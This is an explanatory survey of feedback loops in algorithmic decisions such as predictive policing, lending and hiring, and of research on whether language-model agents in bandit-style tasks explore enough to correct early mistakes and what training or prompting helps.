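Police hear about some crimes from residents and discover others on patrol. If software sends patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime, they will discover more crime there and add it to the record.

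In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software, to police records and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and similar across racial groups. But the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, because past drug arrests were concentrated in a few neighborhoods.

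That result shows the algorithm reproducing an existing bias, not creating a new one. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

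*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with an urn that contains a ball for every recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area it stands for. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

If the neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts. Ensign and colleagues used starting counts of 609 and 379 for two Oakland neighborhoods. If crime rates there were equal, the model would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first and would never learn that the rates were the same.

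If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the area with more crime approaches 100%. But this can be extremely slow. If each area starts with 100 balls, area B typically needs roughly 200,000 recorded crimes before it gets two-thirds of the patrols. With rates this close, the starting counts matter more in practice. Patrols concentrate faster if the rates differ more and old records expire. In a simulation with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, where 1% of the balls disappeared daily, all patrols ended up in the busier neighborhood, although its fair share was 56.7%.

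Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, and reports reflect true crime rates, the formula gives the busier neighborhood about 60% of patrols.

Unlike the lender, the urn model uses its record incorrectly, because it counts the crimes police found without adjusting for how often they looked. Suppose police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B, which the urn model counts as a ninefold difference. Dividing by the number of days shows that the rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues' correction has the same effect. If an area gets 90% of patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes police discover there, and if it gets 10%, the system discards 10%. That leaves an average of 0.9 crimes in each area.

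In year-long simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction kept predictions close to the true ratio of crime rates, although they remained noisy. The correction requires police to be equally good at finding crime everywhere. If two neighborhoods have equal crime, but officers stop more people in one and so discover twice as much of the crime there, the corrected system will still estimate that it has twice as much crime as the other.

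Evidence from real deployments is scarce. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent studies existed because vendors had not released their raw data, and that Lum and Isaac had not used predictions PredPol made for police. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analyzed a randomized trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. But analysts work from police records too, so the trial can't show whether those records are biased or become more so over the years.

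### When the decision changes the outcome

Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves, not just which ones the learner sees. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of a lender that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

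Suppose a lender charges 10% interest if it predicts a default risk below 10%, and 30% otherwise. One group of borrowers would default 5% of the time at the lower rate and 20% of the time at the higher one. If the lender has always charged this group 30%, its data show a 20% default rate, and retraining its model always confirms that the group is risky. If a default loses the whole loan, the lender earns 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 for every 100 it lends. At the lower rate it would earn 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and far fewer borrowers would default.

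Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes such cases by letting the data depend on the model. If a lender uses a model $\theta$, the population responds with a distribution of cases $D(\theta)$. With $\ell(\theta)$ for the model's prediction error on a case, there are two standards for a good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(\theta)] \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{D(\theta)}[\ell(\theta)]$$

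A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest error once the population has responded to it. Retraining fits the next model to the latest data, without accounting for how that model will change the data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the population's response is weak enough, but that model can still be a bad one. Suppose the interest rate rises with the predicted risk $q$, so that the actual risk becomes $0.05 + 0.8q$. A lender that starts by predicting 10% observes a default rate of 13%, then predicts 13% and observes 15.4%, and eventually settles at 25%, where its prediction matches the default rate. If it had predicted zero risk for everyone, only 5% would have defaulted, and its average squared error would have been 0.05 instead of 0.19.

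*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines this with the problem of missing outcomes. It shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce the model furthest from the right one, even if decisions don't change anyone's behavior. In the paper's example, everyone would repay. One applicant in ten belongs to group B and the rest to group A. The model has one adjustable number, and increasing it raises B's predicted repayment rate and lowers A's by the same amount. Once the number is above zero, the lender accepts only group B, sees that they all repay, and raises the number to its limit.

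If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, it would set the number to zero and accept both groups. The example depends on a wrong model as well as missing data, because no setting lets the lender predict that both groups will repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose including rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within limits. The limits come from accepted applicants with similar features and from an assumption about how quickly repayment rates can change with those features. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than the alternatives to the stable model that a lender with complete data would reach. By the end, it placed the average repayment rate of rejected applicants between about 16% and 24%.

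The lender can't test the assumption about similar applicants on accepted applicants alone, so it has to accept a few of the others at random or rely on outside knowledge. The model is also guaranteed only to stay near the stable one, which may be far from optimal.

### Who bears the cost of exploring?

Nearly every remedy works better if the decision-maker explores by sometimes accepting people it would otherwise reject, but the risks differ between fields. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of everyone's time. A failed loan costs the lender money and can damage the borrower's credit for years, so exploring can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In policing, exploring means patrolling an area without good evidence of crime there, and Lum and Isaac point out that heavy policing harms residents' health and raises the risk of police violence.

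Not exploring also causes losses, but they are harder to see. Wei notes that the loss from a rejection is unknowable, because nobody observes what the person would have done. Fairness checks can miss this loss for the same reason. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of such people in one group and 40% in another. If it looks only at those it accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show that this check can never fail. They propose a method that estimates the missing outcomes and rewards exploration that improves those estimates.

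The harm of a wrong rejection also depends on whether the applicant can go elsewhere. In the lender example, if three lenders learn separately about a group with an 80% repayment rate, the chance that all three end up refusing the group is 1 in 64. If they share one record and one model, the chance is 1 in 4.

Lenders can explore without accepting applicants at random. Pacchiano and colleagues temporarily add each new applicant to the training data as if they had repaid, retrain the model and accept the applicant if the new model predicts repayment. A long record of defaults by similar people outweighs the invented repayment, so the method explores mainly where data are scarce. In their tests, the method was three to five times more likely to accept applicants whom the ordinary model had wrongly rejected than those it had rightly rejected.

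Employers can also widen their selection with quotas instead of exploration, but Li and colleagues found that this worked less well. When they gave the non-exploring algorithm quotas that matched the racial makeup of the applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. It had to fill each quota within every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of the batch's quality, while the exploring algorithm could wait for promising candidates. When the exploring algorithm had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, its estimated hiring rate was only slightly lower, and Black and Hispanic applicants still made up 14% of its interviews, a larger share than human recruiters chose.

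## Do language-model agents explore enough to correct early mistakes?

Language-model agents often explore too little to correct early mistakes, although this depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from bandit problems with a few options, and much of it comes from older models.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, for example by ordering experiments or handing tasks to other agents. Before each choice, it reads a prompt that contains the task and a record of its earlier choices and their results. Its parameters usually don't change during the run, so it learns about the options only from this text. An early failure can therefore lead it to avoid an option for the rest of the run.

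A language-model agent has no explicit posterior. It chooses its next action based on the text, perhaps after writing out some reasoning, so researchers have to infer its beliefs from what it writes and does. The theorems about Bayesian learners therefore don't predict how it will behave.

### Measuring a failure to explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five options. The best option paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. Two of their measures have become common:

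- The greedy share is the fraction of rounds in which the agent picks the option with the highest average so far.
- A suffix failure at round $t$ means that the agent never picks the best option from that round until the end of the run.

In runs of 100 rounds, a greedy algorithm never chose the best option in the second half (a "suffix failure") 48% of the time, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. GPT-4 with a basic prompt failed this way in five out of ten runs. When the runs were extended to 500 rounds, it abandoned the best option in more than 60% of them.

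Rewards alone can hide a failure to explore. In the 100-round runs, GPT-4's median reward was higher than Thompson sampling's because some runs found the best option early and stayed with it. The greedy share can also mislead, because an agent can switch among inferior options without ever returning to the best one. GPT-4 picked the leading option in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for UCB, but it abandoned the best option far more often.

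Avoiding suffix failures isn't enough either. When GPT-4 had to state a probability for each option, it had no suffix failures, but it kept spreading its choices across all five options and earned less.

### Early commitment

GPT-5 showed a similar problem in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to delegate each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. It saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though in many runs it was the worse one.

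Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would see the worse one ahead about 20% of the time. But the agents committed to one peer after a few results, when they had almost no evidence about which was better. The UCB algorithm used the better peer more reliably than they did.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, but the model may still repeat its choice after most losses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, with 200 runs of 100 rounds in each condition. When two options were each rewarded 25% of the time, the models at temperature 0 chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. This did not lower their expected reward, since the options were equal, but they had not gathered the evidence to show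 that. At temperature 2, DeepSeek still stayed with its choice after about 85% of losses.

Temperature has a limited effect on a model that strongly favors one option. Raising it from 1 to 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 999 to 1 become about 32 to 1. The added randomness also isn't directed toward the options the agent knows least about. When one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini became much less rigid at temperature 2, but it picked the better option in only 65% of rounds, down from 98%. The models in this study had to answer with a single token, so the results may not apply to models that reason before choosing.

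### Newer models and larger problems

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests the most recent models. It simulates a laboratory where an agent can make 60 noisy measurements before nominating one of 160,000 candidates, most of which don't work. After each round of four measurements, the agent can try new candidates or re-test old ones. The table compares five models with a simple scripted rule that mostly tries small changes to its best candidate. The best possible score is 8.76.

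| Agent | Share of re-tests, artificial data | Score of final pick, artificial data | Score of final pick, real protein data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

On the artificial data, every model did slightly worse than the script. The protein results varied far more. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly above the script, although its lead is uncertain. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run.

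Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the artificial data, it re-tested so little that 78% of its final picks were based on a single measurement. The highest of many single measurements is likely to be lucky, just as the reported average of a winning treatment tends to be too high. So an agent can fail to correct a lucky result as well as an unlucky one.

This differs from a standard bandit problem because there are far more candidates than measurements and similar candidates have similar values. Results from bandits with two or five options may not carry over to it or to agents' other work. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents could explore three simulated environments for up to 100 steps, with no task except to gather useful information. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the predefined checkpoints, and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%. GPT-4.1 also stopped much sooner, after an average of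 25 to 51 steps, depending on the environment. So some models explore widely when asked to, but these results don't show that they would do so while pursuing a reward.

### Do the agents misjudge the odds?

An agent might stop exploring because it draws the wrong conclusions from its past results. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, looked for this problem in five leading models that chose experiments from seven scientific data sets. They used another language model to infer the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning. The agents' existing beliefs partly predicted how those beliefs would change, which would not happen with a Bayesian learner. The pattern indicates that the agents overreacted to new data. Overreaction makes an unlucky start more damaging, as it does in models of human learners who give recent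 payoffs too much weight.

Wang and colleagues' data seem to point the other way. In a standard learning model fitted to the data, each payoff typically moved the agents' estimates only 9% to 33% of the way toward that payoff. However, the fitted measure of how strictly the agents followed their estimates was almost always at the top of its allowed range, so the model may not describe these agents well. The tasks were also very different.

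The names of the options can distort an agent's judgment too. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice among three options with fixed payoffs, so one try of each was enough to find the best. They scaled regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had random strings for names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the scenario. These names affected Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite much less, and its regret was at most 0.27. Each condition had only ten runs.

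A Bayesian learner that trusted the labels could make the same mistake. Getting 25 from the option called "Highest" would give that learner no reason to try the one called "Lowest". The failure would then come from a bad prior, and a better exploration rule would help only if it sometimes overrode that prior.

### Do they judge well but choose greedily?

Agents sometimes work out which option to choose but then choose another. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B, an older model, to calculate the UCB value of each option and act on the result. It identified the right option in 87% of cases. When its calculation was right, it picked that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it picked the best option it had already tried.

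*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in three models that process images as well as text. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder and can name a cup at any time. Before each action, it lists the answers it considers possible. The untrained models were told to wait until the evidence identified the answer. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, they committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task.

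Reasoning may narrow this gap. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated gpt-oss-20b's beliefs and preferences as it moved through a simple maze. Its actions fitted those estimates better after it had reasoned, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. The whole maze was visible, so the experiment tested how the model acted on information, not how it explored to get it.

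Greed isn't the only reason agents explore too little. The agents that Akke and colleagues studied tried to explore but were bad at finding something new to try. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, but most of the experiments they chose were close to ones already recorded in the prompt. Removing this record restored exploration.

### Does training reward short-run success?

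Training can teach a model to give up on options too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandit problems of 50 rounds and tested them on problems of up to 300. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 runs with five options. The last column counts the runs in which the model never picked the best option after the halfway point.

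| Agent | Average reward | Picked the best option | Greedy share | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Trained on the payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
| Trained on UCB's written calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 |

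Training raised the average reward but also made the agent more likely to abandon the best option. The counts are small, so the difference between three failures and six could easily be chance. Still, the model's reasoning shows how it could happen. UCB itself usually picks the leading option, so an agent can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by acting greedily. The agent rewarded in this way ended up using a formula that resembles UCB's but has a different bonus for uncertainty:

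$$\text{UCB: } \; 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Learned version: } \; 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log (n+1)}{n}}$$

Unlike UCB's bonus, the learned bonus doesn't grow while an option goes untried. Suppose one option has a steady average of 1.0 and another has an average of 0.4 after three tries. UCB tries the second option again by about round 240. Under the learned formula, its value stays at 0.74, so it is not tried again unless the first option's average falls.

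Rewarding only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. In the cup task, an agent that guesses between two remaining cups is right half the time, and each correct guess earns about the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues found that training on such rewards made the models less accurate on average. In *Look Before You Leap*, Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of checkpoints before training on task rewards and 18.8% afterward.

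But training on rewards doesn't always reduce exploration. Schmied and colleagues found that, after an initial drop, it raised the share of options Gemma 2 2B tried in a ten-option bandit by 12 percentage points. The effect seems to depend on both the reward and the starting model. These results don't show how much training contributes to the behavior of commercial models such as GPT-5, whose training is not public.

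### What helps

Summarizing the record helped GPT-4, but only in combination with other changes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found one prompt that worked well. It gave each option's number of tries and average payoff, hinted at the need to explore, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, 3% had suffix failures, compared with 12% for the same prompt with an unsummarized record. In Karim and Keon's larger problem, a summary changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. For the models that re-tested too much, a list of ten untried candidates worked much better. On the protein data, the list raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points.

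Instructions to explore have mixed effects. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that older models did better when told to maximize reward by "finding out" which option was best, but GPT-4 still struggled when two options' success rates differed by only 0.2. In Austin and colleagues' experiments, a warning about the labels and an instruction to explore usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were accurate.

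Making the agent explore can be more effective. When Schmied and colleagues had agents try every option once at the start, Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as UCB. Rewarding a smaller model during training for trying new options raised the share of options it tried from about 50% to 70%.

Training on UCB's choices and calculations also brings small models close to UCB's performance, but they may not learn the method reliably. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1 made arithmetic errors when payoffs could be negative.

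Sin and colleagues instead used a simulator to compute the exact posterior at each step, and rewarded agents for continuing when the evidence was insufficient and answering when it was sufficient. After this training, when the evidence was insufficient and an agent's own list still contained several answers, the agent committed to one on at most 2.2% of turns. The share of runs that ended with a sufficiently supported answer rose from 8% to 51% on one set of tasks, from 0.4% to 12% on another and from 36% to 74% on a third. This method requires a training environment in which the posterior can be calculated.

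Another approach is to let an exploration algorithm choose each agent's peers. Choi and colleagues used a version of UCB that predicts how useful each peer will be from features such as its past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. This improved results across several models and tasks. Agents that were given the same information and asked to balance exploration and exploitation themselves often did worse than agents with randomly chosen peers.

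Waiting until the end to check for mistakes is less effective. Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on the artificial data and used the last four measurements to re-test its leading candidates. This recovered only about 23% of the loss from nominating the wrong candidate, because by then dozens of candidates had one measurement each.
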